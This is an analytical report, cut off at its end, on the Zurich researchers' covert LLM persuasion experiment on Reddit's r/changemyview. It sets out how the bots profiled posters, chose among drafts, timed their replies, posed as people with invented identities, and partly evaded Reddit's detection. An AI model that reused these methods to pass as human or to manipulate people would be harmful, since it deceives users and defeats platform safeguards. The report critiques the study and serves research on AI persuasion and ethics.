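# The University of Zurich's Covert AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit's r/changemyview

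## The forum, the approved study and how the accounts posted, 2024 to March 2025

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a research team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, without telling anyone there that they were using AI. The team wanted to measure how often large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could change strangers' minds in ordinary online discussion. The forum's volunteer moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025. Reddit then banned the team's accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish.

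### The forum and its rules

Reddit is a collection of separate forums, called subreddits, which volunteers run under each forum's own rules. Kal Turnbull, a Scottish 17-year-old, founded r/changemyview (CMV) in 2013. People post opinions there that they accept may be flawed, to hear the case against them. The forum had 3.8 million members in April 2025, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). Membership overstates a subreddit's size because people rarely leave; in March 2026 the forum had about 1.1 million visitors a week.

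A thread about teachers' pay shows how a discussion runs. *Can AI Change Your View?*, a short unreviewed draft (an extended abstract) and the only write-up of the researchers' results known to have circulated, reproduces the thread with light edits. The original poster, or OP, argued that American schools should pay more to teachers of subjects that are hard to staff. One user replied that paying physics and English teachers differently would breed resentment and damage cooperation between departments. The OP thanked this user for raising factors they had ignored and awarded a delta (Δ), the mark a user gives to a comment that changed their view. Another user criticized the proposal as free-market thinking misapplied to a public good. The OP was unmoved and pointed out that the military already pays some specialists extra. The user answered that all teachers do the same basic job and that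 a raise for everyone would be better, and this second attempt earned a delta.

The two direct replies to the post are root-level comments, which under the forum's rules must challenge or question at least one part of the stated view. Further down the thread, anyone may agree with the OP, as somebody did here. A comment at any depth can earn a delta. The forum shows each user's delta count beside their name, and regulars regard deltas as an honour.

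The forum is unusually convenient for studying persuasion because it keeps a public record of when people say they have changed their minds. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had used material from the forum to test its own models, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). One of the forum's moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to give researchers data and help, especially when approached beforehand, and pointed to a list of studies in which the forum had taken part.

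The forum's rules ban undisclosed bots and AI-generated content, and Reddit's rules forbid misleading impersonation. The CMV Mod Team (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, told members that the researchers had not contacted the moderators before the study and that the moderators would have refused if asked. Rule 3 of the forum limits accusations against other users, so in an ordinary thread, a user who suspected that a commenter was a machine had some reason not to say so. The moderators assured members in the same announcement that the rule did not stop them from discussing the fake accounts there.

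### Why the researchers wanted a live forum

By 2024 there was already a good deal of evidence that LLMs can persuade people. The extended abstract cites studies in which models matched or outperformed human persuaders. It also cites Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI could durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The researchers objected that most of this evidence came from controlled online experiments, many of which relied on crowdworkers, who are paid to take part and know they are being observed. Results from that setting may not carry over to people who argue on a forum of their own accord, which psychologists call a problem of ecological validity.

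The researchers explained the secrecy in a statement on Reddit, which The Washington Post quoted. They argued that an experiment based on consent cannot show how people behave when they do not know that someone is trying to persuade them, as would be the case if a malicious actor deployed the bots. They also wrote to the moderators that disclosing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible".

The argument is a strong one against laboratory studies, though r/changemyview only partly fills the gap they leave. The researchers described the forum as an ethical setting because its users ask for arguments against their own views, but that also means they are not much like the usual targets of a covert influence campaign.

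### What the ethics committee reviewed

In April 2024, the ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences received an application for a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in "value-based political discourse". According to the university's account in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the project comprised four studies, one of which would place LLM-driven conversational agents in online forums and subreddits. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* adds that this was the only one to involve AI bots.

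The committee singled out that study as "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to a university spokesperson in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice was not binding. The spokesperson said that the committee's assessments are recommendations and that researchers are responsible for carrying out their projects.

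Two of the recommendations leave room for interpretation. A team can claim to have informed people as much as possible, and the researchers later said the committee had acknowledged that prior consent was impractical. The recommendation to comply with the rules is harder to get around. The forum bans undisclosed AI, so a covert study could not have fully complied, and the researchers admitted to the moderators that they had broken the ban. In the extended abstract, they wrote only one sentence on the matter, stating that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The committee had approved it, under number 24.04.01, but with advice that ruled out running it the way the team did.

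It is also unclear whether the committee reviewed this design. According to the CMV Mod Team, the researchers switched during the experiment from the "values based arguments" in the original authorisation to "personalized and fine-tuned arguments" without first consulting the committee. The moderators did not explain the earlier term, but it presumably meant arguments that appeal to moral or political values, which would fit the project's title. The moderators are a party to the dispute, and the university neither confirmed nor denied their claim in its statement to 404 Media. The claim does closely match the extended abstract, in which one of the experiment's three conditions used personal traits of the OP and another used a model fine-tuned with extra training on selected examples.

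The university's procedures may have made such a change easy. The researchers had told the moderators about a provision for group applications, which lets a team apply before fully defining each study. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), it is unclear whether the design changed in response to the committee's advice or for some other reason.

The university later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the Reddit study only afterwards, and that no Zurich researchers or students worked on it while it ran. But in its notice to the moderators, the team described the message as the disclosure step of a study that the university had approved. Both statements could be true, in which case the team no longer belonged to the university and was relying on an approval it had obtained while its leader still worked there.

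### From a post to a reply

Software chose the posts and wrote the accounts' replies, and a researcher checked each reply. *Can AI Change Your View?* describes these steps, using a post about teacher pay as an example.

New posts first went through a filter run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. It searched the web through Perplexity AI and judged whether each post could be answered with knowledge from before 2024. The earliest training data cutoff among the experiment's models was December 2023, and a reply that missed a year of news would presumably have been weak or suspicious. The teacher-pay post passes easily because it doesn't depend on recent events.

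Software then assigned the post at random to one of three conditions:

- **Generic:** the model received only the title and text of the post.
- **Personalization:** the model also received inferred traits of the OP.
- **Community Aligned:** the reply came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas before the experiment.

The draw was stratified, meaning that the software randomised posts within groups based on a topic model (a program that groups texts by subject) and the Flesch readability score (a formula based on the length of words and sentences). This would spread posts about schools, for example, over all three conditions, and make it less likely that a difference between conditions arose because one got easier topics by chance.

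Suppose the draw put the teacher-pay post in Personalization. Another LLM would then go through the OP's last 100 posts and comments and infer gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The instructions for this step, reprinted by 404 Media, offered six age bands, a short list of options for gender and ethnicity, free text for a city or country, and a choice of progressive, conservative or centrist, with "unknown" available throughout. They also listed clues to look for, such as a mention of a local sports team for location, or a reference to college or retirement for age. The same instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The researchers said the personalisation used only broad sociodemographic traits, but The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* points out that the plan they had registered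 before the experiment included instructions to use personal information to write more persuasive arguments.

The system generated 16 candidate replies for each post. In the Generic and Personalization conditions, it used a combination of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which were leading models in 2024 but have since been superseded. The Community Aligned condition used a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o.

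An LLM judge ranked the 16 candidates in a knockout tournament, which takes four rounds and 15 head-to-head comparisons. Only the winner went forward. The extended abstract does not name the judging model or give the criterion it applied. In the researchers' illustration, the winning reply to the teacher-pay post opens by claiming that the plan would worsen the teacher shortage.

A member of the team reviewed every comment for harmful or unethical content, and the researchers told the moderators that they had written none of the comments themselves. The reviewer let through comments that used invented identities, including that of a statutory rape survivor.

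One of the accounts then posted the reply after a random delay of 10 to 180 minutes. The software drew the delay from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on about 15 minutes and cut off at those limits. The extended abstract does not give the width of the curve, so readers cannot work out how often a reply waited an hour or more.

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the archive of comments that the moderators released with Reddit's permission, and found a median length of 226 words. Their figures of 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads also suggest that the accounts rarely stayed to argue. The human user in the teacher-pay thread won a delta on the second attempt, but the AI accounts almost never tried twice in the same thread.

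### How many comments, and from how many accounts

The published totals disagree with one another, and only some of the differences have an explanation.

| Source | Posts and comments | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| *Can AI Change Your View?* | 1,061 posts commented on, 478 kept for analysis | no figure |
| CMV Mod Team | no figure | 13 still active, others already removed |
| The Washington Post | about 1,700 comments | 34 launched, 13 left after two weeks |
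| The Decoder | 1,783 comments | no figure |
| Jaidka and Ahmed | 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads | 33 |

The researchers said they launched 34 accounts and that 21 were shadow-banned within the first two weeks, meaning those accounts could still view the forum but nobody else could see their posts. That leaves 13, the number on the moderators' list of active accounts. The bans are also consistent with a Reddit spokesperson's remark to Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. The archive has 33 accounts, and Jaidka and Ahmed give both totals in their paper without commenting on the difference. Perhaps one account never posted anything that survived.

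The researchers explain that they discarded every post that was later deleted. This removed 583 of the 1,061 posts, or 55 per cent, and left 478. A loss that large matters for the persuasion rates they reported, which were three to six times the rate for ordinary users.

The archive contains 1,515 threads, 454 more than the 1,061 posts counted in the extended abstract. Repeat comments cannot explain the gap, because there were hardly any. The extended abstract describes the experiment as still under way, so some comments must have come after its count, but they explain only part of the gap. The count runs into March 2025, and by 17 March the experiment was over and the researchers had written to the moderators. The researchers said the 13 surviving accounts posted 10 to 15 comments a day. This must be the combined total, since 10 a day from each account would have produced more than 15,000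 comments in four months. At that rate, the accounts could have posted at most about 250 more comments after the count.

Some of the rest may be comments from the shadow-banned accounts. Nobody could see those comments, so they could not have earned a delta, and the researchers would have had good reason to leave them out. This is a guess, because the extended abstract does not mention the bans. Some of the surplus threads may also come from other subreddits. Jaidka and Ahmed describe everything in the archive as comments on r/changemyview, but it contains material from five subreddits.

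No source explains the 251-comment gap between the press figure of 1,783 and the archive's 1,532. The archive includes 33 of the 34 accounts, so the gap cannot come from omitting the accounts that Reddit removed early. Individual comments may have disappeared before anyone compiled the archive. Both totals average between 12 and 15 comments a day over four months, which matches the pace the researchers reported, so neither looks like a plain error.

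An outsider with the archive could try to settle some of this by recounting, but the released comments aren't labeled with the condition or the model that produced them. Nobody can use them to reconstruct the 478 observations or to check how many of those fell under Generic, Personalization or Community Aligned.

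## The reported persuasion rates and how well they hold up

*Can AI Change Your View?* reports that all three versions of the AI earned deltas far more often than the forum's ordinary users. The most successful, Personalization, earned them for 18 per cent of its comments, compared with a human baseline of 2.7 per cent.

| Condition | Persuasive rate | 95% interval | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
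|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 0.180 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 0.168 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community Aligned | 0.090 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 0.027 | 0.02 to 0.03 | – | – |

Each interval shows the range in which the true rate plausibly lies. The intervals are wide because each condition had only about 160 posts, but none of the AI intervals overlaps the baseline's, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers describe the AI rates as three to six times the baseline. Dividing the reported rates by the baseline gives 3.3 for Community Aligned, 6.2 for Generic and 6.7 for Personalization.

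The researchers also compared the AI with individual users. They calculated a persuasion rate for each person who had posted at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment. They counted as experts those in this group who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. Personalization had a higher rate than 98 per cent of the experts, while about a quarter of the experts did better than Community Aligned. The researchers report that the rankings held up when they changed the two thresholds.

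They then wrote that Personalization was approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI. They cite *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* by Morris and colleagues (2024), which grades AI systems partly by the share of skilled people they outperform. A high rank for deltas on one forum is weak evidence for such a strong claim.

The extended abstract is not peer-reviewed, and the researchers have not released the data behind it. Outsiders cannot recompute the AI rates from the unlabelled comments, but they can check whether the reported numbers are consistent with one another.

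### The discarded posts

The rates cover only the 478 posts (45 per cent) that had not been deleted by the time of the analysis. The researchers do not say who deleted the others or how many were deleted from each condition.

Deletion probably wasn't random. Original posters who stay long enough to award a delta are presumably less likely to delete their posts than those who get annoyed or lose interest. If so, the remaining threads over-represent successful persuasion. The AI's replies may also have influenced deletion, since they came first. If one condition led more posters to delete than another, the comparison between conditions would be biased too.

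If the 478 analysed posts were split evenly, each condition had about 159, and the printed rates imply roughly 29 deltas for Personalization, 27 for Generic and 14 for Community Aligned. The result therefore rests on about 70 successful comments, or 14.6 per cent of those analysed. If none of the 583 discarded posts had yielded a delta, the overall rate would be about 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6 per cent, which is still more than twice the baseline. The Community Aligned rate would be 14 out of about 354, or 4 per cent, with a confidence interval of roughly 2.4 to 6.5 per cent, which includes the baseline.

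This worst case is unfair to the AI unless the human baseline also counts replies to deleted posts. If those replies rarely earned deltas, counting them would lower the baseline too. The researchers do not say whether they excluded deleted posts from the baseline. If they did exclude them, the original comparison is fairer than it looks.

The researchers elsewhere cited a total of 137 deltas, nearly twice the 70 that the rates imply. The figures could both be correct, because the 70 are comments that earned a delta within the 478 analysed posts, while the 137 appears to be the total for all the accounts. That total would include deltas on posts that later disappeared, deltas awarded after the extended abstract's count, and any second delta on the same comment. It also fits the publicly reported totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account that Jaidka and Ahmed mention, since it averages 10.5 across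 the 13 surviving accounts.

Subtracting the deltas earned in the analysed posts from the total leaves about 67 for the remaining comments. Their success rate was therefore roughly 5 to 6.5 per cent, depending on whether the accounts posted 1,783 or 1,532 comments in total. That is less than half the rate in the analysed posts. Across all the accounts' comments, the rate would be between 7.7 and 8.9 per cent, about three times the baseline.

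This check is crude because it combines counts from different sources, and some of the extra comments may have come from shadow-banned accounts. But if the 137 is right, the AI beat the average commenter, probably by a factor closer to three than six. The higher factor would require a baseline that also leaves out deleted posts.

### The comparison with human commenters

The experiment chose at random among three kinds of AI comment, with no condition in which a person replied or the accounts didn't comment. The randomisation therefore supports comparisons among the kinds of AI comment, but not the comparison between AI and humans that made the headlines. The human baseline comes from a separate count of root-level comments, which differed from the AI comments in several ways besides authorship.

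Each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts, while the baseline includes every root-level comment, even hasty ones. The comparison is reasonable for estimating what a determined operator could achieve, since such an operator would also generate many drafts and pick one, but it is a poor test of whether a typical AI comment is more persuasive than a typical human one.

The accounts also skipped posts that needed knowledge from 2024 or later, and the researchers do not say whether they removed the same posts from the baseline. Many of the AI's replies would also have arrived while the OP was still reading, whereas the baseline includes comments posted long afterwards. The researchers write that the results held when they controlled for the time between post and comment, and were consistent across topics and readability levels, but they do not include any of these analyses.

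The baseline favors humans in one respect, because the researchers credited a root-level comment with a delta if one appeared anywhere in the replies beneath it. The user in the teacher-pay discussion who persuaded the OP on the second attempt would count as a success, whereas the AI accounts seldom made a second attempt. A user whose comment only started a thread in which someone else was persuasive might also count.

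The ranking against individual users deals with part of the problem and is better evidence than the "three to six times" figure, because it leaves out people who rarely comment and singles out those with a record of success. However, the researchers state that the baseline covers only root-level comments, but do not say whether the individual rates do too. If those rates include replies further down a thread, many of which agree with the OP or address someone else, they would make experienced users look less persuasive than they are.

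A more convincing test would compare each AI comment with human root-level comments left on the same post at about the same time. The researchers had the material for this comparison, but the extended abstract doesn't include it.

### What a delta measures

A delta is awarded publicly and can mark a small concession. The OP in the teacher-pay thread awarded one and still defended the proposal against someone else. The researchers did not ask any OP later whether the change had lasted. They also had no measure of how many people became more attached to their original view after reading an AI comment, because the forum has no mark for that.

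Invented personal experiences may partly explain the reported persuasion rates. Claiming first-hand experience of a topic can win a kind of trust that an honest commenter without that experience cannot. Jaidka and Ahmed found appeals to first-hand experience in 64.7 per cent of the archived comments and references to outside sources in 74.8 per cent. Both figures are far higher than earlier studies found in human comments on the forum, though those studies looked at different threads.

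Jaidka and Ahmed had an LLM label the comments but did not test which features were associated with deltas, so the fabrications could account for much of the AI's success or very little of it. If the AI persuaded people mainly by posing as a witness, the rates would show what a dishonest operator can do with an LLM, without establishing that LLMs argue better than people.

Some of the OPs may have been bots. Jaidka and Ahmed note that members of the forum raised this possibility after the disclosure, and the researchers describe no check for it. A bot might award deltas freely or never award one, so it is hard to say whether bots would raise or lower the reported rates. They would also affect the human baseline.

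### Whether personal data helped

The rates for Personalization and Generic differ by 1.2 percentage points, or about two deltas, which is too little to show which was more persuasive. With groups of this size, the true difference could be anywhere from about 7 points in Generic's favour to 9 points in Personalization's (calculated from the printed rates). To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 1.2 points, the researchers would have needed about 15,000 posts in each condition.

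Other studies disagree on how much tailoring messages to their readers adds to persuasion. In a randomised trial by Salvi and colleagues (2024), which Jaidka and Ahmed summarise, people who debated an LLM that had their personal data changed their attitudes more than people who debated a human, and the advantage was smaller when the LLM didn't have the data. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested four types of persuasive AI and found that all of them changed attitudes, but they found no evidence that microtargeting (customising a message to its recipient) was much more persuasive than using a single generic message.

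The Reddit result looks more like Argyle's, but it is too imprecise to count against Salvi's. There are also reasons to expect personalization to help less on the forum. Participants in Salvi's trial supplied their own details, whereas the Reddit system had to guess an OP's age or politics from old comments. The Generic model also already had the OP's account of what they believed and why, which is probably more useful for writing a rebuttal than the OP's age range.

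The Community Aligned result is more surprising. Despite its extra training on successful comments, this condition did only about half as well as the other two. Imitating successful users might have made the AI more like them and so less unusually persuasive. But the condition also used a single model, while the others drew on three, so the design cannot separate the effect of the extra training from the effect of using only one model. The CMV Mod Team objected that the use of several models raised doubts about the findings, and the objection has some force here.

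### Whether anyone noticed

The researchers report that users never raised concerns that the accounts' comments might be AI-generated. They take this as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities.

The lack of AI accusations in the threads is weak evidence that users didn't suspect AI, because Rule 3 discouraged such accusations. A suspicious user could have reported a comment or written to the moderators privately, and the researchers would have seen neither. Other users may have had doubts and moved on.

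Reddit had removed 21 of the 34 accounts, or 62 per cent, which makes the warning about blending in look overstated, at least for accounts run the way these were. The bans do not refute the narrower claim about users, because Reddit may have reacted to how the accounts behaved without anyone recognising the writing as AI-generated.

The remaining 13 accounts lasted until the experiment ended. The researchers also report that their accounts collected more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, so many readers must have thought the comments deserved an upvote. This is decent evidence that AI comments can be welcome on a forum that bans them. The researchers would have had to ask readers to find out whether they believed a person had written the comments.

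### Two later experiments on AI persuasion

Better-controlled research has since made it more plausible that an AI could be more persuasive than skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without knowing which, and then rated it again. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than randomly recruited online workers did, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing.

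The AI's lead in these results also depended heavily on the human opponent. It moved people about 2.7 times as far as the online workers did, but only about 1.6 times as far as the debaters (calculated here). These ratios do not apply to the forum, because they compare points on an attitude scale rather than deltas, but a baseline that included every commenter, regardless of skill, would tend to exaggerate the AI's lead there in the same way.

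Much of the AI's advantage in these conversations came from supplying more information more quickly. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

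An account on r/changemyview could use only part of this. It could write at length, but it waited at least ten minutes before replying and rarely replied a second time, and the original poster could also read other people's replies. Hackenburg's participants were paid, and each talked with a single partner for a median of six exchanges.

Hackenburg and colleagues also followed up with participants, which the Reddit experiment did not do. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on the OPs who awarded deltas may have faded too.

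*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment with 3,160 participants. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions are spread). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, covert persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted them by 21.

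Kalla's experiment found almost no effect from covert persuasion, but it concealed something different from the Reddit experiment. Kalla's chatbot hid its aim and had to wait for the subject to come up, whereas the Reddit accounts hid that they were AI but argued openly with people who had asked for arguments. In that respect, an OP is closer to someone in Kalla's open conversation, so a high rate of persuasion on r/changemyview is compatible with a very low one among people using a chatbot for something else.

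## Disclosure, Reddit's response and the decision not to publish, March 2025 onward

The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. The researchers first wrote to them on 17 March 2025, according to Jaidka and Ahmed. The researchers apologised for breaking the rule against AI-generated comments but said the subject was important enough to justify it. They also linked to their draft results and listed the accounts that were still active and those Reddit had already removed.

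The researchers told the moderators who they were and asked to "debrief" the forum, meaning to explain to its members what they had been part of. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) quotes a moderator, LucidLeviathan, who recalled that the team seemed surprised by the negative reaction. The moderators asked for an apology and a promise not to publish, and the researchers refused both. Their first message had already included an apology of sorts, so the moderators presumably wanted one for experimenting on people, which is more serious than breaking a forum rule.

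### The complaint and the committee's reply

The moderators also filed an ethics complaint with the university. The CMV Mod Team later published its demands, which were that the university should:

- advise against publication and do whatever it could to prevent it;
- review how it had approved the study, including the provision for group applications;
- state its position publicly and apologise to the forum's users;
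- commit to stronger oversight of AI experiments on people;
- require researchers to get explicit permission from a platform's moderators before any study that involves interacting with users.

The chair of the ethics committee replied some time before 26 April that a careful investigation had taken place, that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, and that the committee would scrutinise such studies more strictly and coordinate with communities beforehand. The committee had no legal authority to stop publication, and the university thought suppressing the work would be disproportionate because, in its view, the project yielded important insights and the risks were "minimal".

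That assessment of the risks wasn't worth much, because it was made before the forum's members knew about the experiment. Nobody who had argued with the accounts could have told the committee that the experiment had upset them. The chair did pass on the researchers' own opinion that the bot had done "little harm".

A university media officer confirmed the warning to Retraction Watch, but the university has not disclosed the warning's contents or whether it carried any consequences. It may have carried none if the recipient was the lead researcher, who, according to the university, had already left in September 2024.

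### The announcement of 26 April

The moderators told the forum about the experiment on Saturday 26 April, 40 days after the researchers' first message. They said they had waited to give the university time to answer the complaint. During those weeks, people who had confided in one of the accounts still did not know they had been talking to an AI. By waiting, the moderators got an official reply that they could publish with the announcement.

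The moderators listed the 13 accounts that were still active and locked their comments, but left the comments visible so that members could read them in context. They also invited the researchers to answer questions through a verified account. The researchers had asked to remain anonymous, and the moderators agreed, warning that they would remove any comment that speculated about the researchers' identities. The university also declined to identify the researchers or their department.

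In the discussion that followed, the researchers apologised for any disruption but defended the study, The Washington Post reported. They soon stopped answering questions and referred journalists to the university.

### What Reddit caught and what it removed

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, posted in the forum on the evening of Monday 28 April. He called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and wrote that it was wrong both morally and legally, 404 Media reported. Reddit had banned every account associated with the experiment and was contacting the university and the research team with "formal legal demands". Lee did not specify the demands and did not immediately respond when The Washington Post asked about them.

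Lee wrote that Reddit, like the moderators, had not known about the experiment in advance. In the same post, quoted in Deccan Herald, he wrote that the company had detected many of the fake accounts. Both statements can be true, because Reddit's safety teams look for inauthentic accounts and can remove one without learning who runs it or why.

Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of the accounts in their first two weeks. The other 13 were still active when the moderators published their list, and Reddit banned them only afterward. So any account that got through the first two weeks apparently lasted for months. Perhaps Reddit's systems were mainly good at spotting new accounts that behaved oddly, and had much less evidence to use once an account had built up a normal-looking history.

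Reddit also removed the AI comments that were still up, after contacting the moderators, who had planned to let members read them first. Many of the comments soon disappeared, but 404 Media had archived some of them, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

Lee promised that Reddit would keep improving its detection of inauthentic content. A spokesperson told Research Live that the company had refined its automated tools because of the incident, but did not give enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the tools would now catch a similar set of accounts.

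### The reversal on publication

On 28 April, Retraction Watch reported that the university stood by its approval of the study. The next day, a university spokesperson told the outlet that the researchers had decided not to publish. By 30 April, the researchers had also closed public access to the draft.

The university presented the decision not to publish as the researchers' own. This fit its position that researchers are responsible for their own projects, and it meant the university never had to retract its earlier opinion. It had argued that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Within a few days it announced that there would be no publication, without saying whether it still held that view.

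It is unclear why the researchers decided not to publish. They had held out through more than a month of private correspondence, then gave in within three days of the announcement while facing an angry forum, international press coverage and a legal threat from Reddit. According to The Atlantic, one of them wrote to Giovanni Spitale, another scholar at the university, that the team was receiving dozens of death threats, although it isn't clear whether the threats began before the decision. The arguments for and against publication had not changed since the chair's letter, so pressure seems a more likely explanation than a new view of the merits.

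Publicity had less effect on the university's other measures. The chair's letter had already included the formal warning and the promise of stricter review. The university afterwards added a further investigation, which would also examine how it had originally assessed the project. This was close to the internal review that the moderators had demanded.

### Whether the researchers should have published

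The moderators' main argument was that publication would encourage other researchers to intrude on communities like theirs. They considered losing the paper a reasonable penalty for the intrusion. The argument has considerable merit. Academics build careers on publications, so a formal warning that nobody outside the university can read is a weak deterrent compared with losing a paper. If a team can break a forum's rules, apologise and still publish, other teams will expect to be able to do the same.

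However, refusing to publish unethical research only deters people who want to publish. Independent Tech Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), a statement by members of an international coalition of technology researchers, condemns the Zurich study but suggests that companies are probably running many more unethical AI experiments with even less oversight. The coalition asked journal editors and peer reviewers to be more vigilant, and asked regulators and the industry to support disclosure of experiments on the public, which would also reach companies that don't publish their work.

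The moderators also argued that the study showed nothing new, citing existing research on personalised arguments and OpenAI's tests, which had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. This is less convincing, because the Zurich experiment measured whether OPs awarded deltas to new replies, which can't be done with downloaded threads. But it measured this badly. More than half the posts were discarded and the human baseline wasn't comparable, so the chair's claim of "important insights" was also an overstatement.

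On the other side, the findings concerned a risk to the public. Forum users, platforms and governments all have an interest in knowing how well AI accounts can change people's minds on a forum without being noticed. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told The Washington Post that the researchers were right about the challenges AI poses but had studied them in the wrong way.

The paper's claims also spread without formal publication. Retraction Watch replaced the dead link to the draft with a copy it had downloaded. In May 2025, Social Media Today quoted the figure of three to six times the human rate and told its readers that the bots could sway people's opinions. Because the paper was withheld, the figure would not go through the peer review that might have corrected it. The Atlantic called it a shame that the accuracy of the results would probably never be fully assessed.

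The moderators have the better argument on journal publication, because an article would have rewarded the researchers and the draft was in poor shape anyway. The case for checking the data is much stronger than the case for publishing an article. The researchers could have given an independent statistician a table showing each post's condition, which posts were later deleted and which comments earned deltas, without the traits they had inferred about each original poster. They would have gained no publication from this, and the public would have learned whether the results held up. The moderators might still have objected to any use of data collected without consent. That position is consistent, but it leaves an unchecked claim in circulation. Better-controlled experiments on AI persuasion have since appeared, so the lack of a check matters less now than in April 2025.

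### The apology and the archive

The researchers eventually offered the forum's members a "full and deeply felt apology" in a post that Research Live quoted. They wrote that they had acted in good faith and that the community's disappointment had made them regret the discomfort the study may have caused. This went further than their apology in March, but they expressed regret for how people had felt about the study. They did not say in the quoted passage that they should not have run it.

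They also said they had permanently stopped using the dataset. Outsiders cannot confirm this, but there is no sign that the researchers have published anything from it since.

The AI's comments became available again when Reddit authorised the moderators to release them as an archive, separate from the one 404 Media had made. The archive lets other people study how the accounts argued without giving the original team a publication. Jaidka and Ahmed considered their analysis of it exempt from ethics review because the posts were public, were not written by humans and contained no identifying information. That seems reasonable for machine-written comments, although some of them quote the people they were answering.

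### What became of the promises

As of October 2026, the university does not appear to have published the result of its investigation. In the introduction to their 2026 paper, Jaidka and Ahmed list the consequences of the affair as the formal warning, the account bans and the removal of the draft, all of which date from spring 2025.

It is also unclear whether the university has changed its rules. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee intended to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments. This is a weaker commitment than the permission requirement the moderators had asked for, since a researcher can consult a forum and then go ahead over its objections. The committee had already advised this team to comply fully with the platform's rules, and the team didn't, so stricter advice would not have helped unless the university had also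 made it binding. The university did not announce any plan to do that. Its statements, as quoted in the press, also did not include the apology to users that the moderators had requested.

Politicians in Zurich seem to have paid the case little attention. The Kantonsrat, the parliament of the canton that owns the university, debated the university's 2024 annual report on 10 November 2025. Members complained about missing statistics on sexual harassment, undisclosed payments to professors and rising costs. One said that science has to be especially trustworthy at a time of fake news, and that this requires ethical conduct from all staff. But according to the minutes, the Kantonsrat's *Jahresbericht der Universität Zürich für das Jahr 2024* (2025), nobody mentioned the Reddit experiment, and the parliament approved the report by 173 votes to 0. The omission may be partly because the experiment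 began in 2024 but became public only in 2025. No separate parliamentary question about the case has come to light, and it is unclear whether any data-protection authority looked into the profiling of OPs.

Neither Reddit nor the university appears to have disclosed what Reddit's legal demands were or whether they were met, and no lawsuit has come to light. The two sides may have settled privately, or Reddit may have dropped the matter once the researchers decided not to publish.

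Reddit has since begun asking some users to prove that they are human, but the only change it has publicly attributed to the experiment is the refinement of its detection tools. In May 2025, Social Media Today linked the company's plans to make clearer which users are human to the backlash over the experiment. The policy that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced on 25 March 2026 deals with bots in general. According to PPC Land, it includes labels for accounts that use automation in permitted ways, continued removal of spam, better tools for reporting suspected bots, and human verification for accounts that behave suspiciously.

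Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit will prompt only accounts that seem "fishy", so most users will never see a verification request. It says Reddit will at first rely on methods such as passkeys and Face ID, which confirm that someone is holding the device. This might stop an operator with thousands of unattended accounts. But the Zurich team ran 34 accounts and had a person review every comment before it was posted, and that person could probably have passed the check.

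## The ethics dispute over consent, invented identities and profiling

Research on people normally begins with informed consent. Researchers explain what a study involves and what could go wrong, and each person decides whether to take part. Some studies can't work this way, because people who know what a researcher is testing may behave differently. Ethics codes therefore allow some deception, usually on condition that researchers debrief participants afterwards.

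Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), an American ethics board could waive consent if four conditions held:

- The research posed no more than minimal risk to its subjects.
- The waiver did not harm their rights and welfare.
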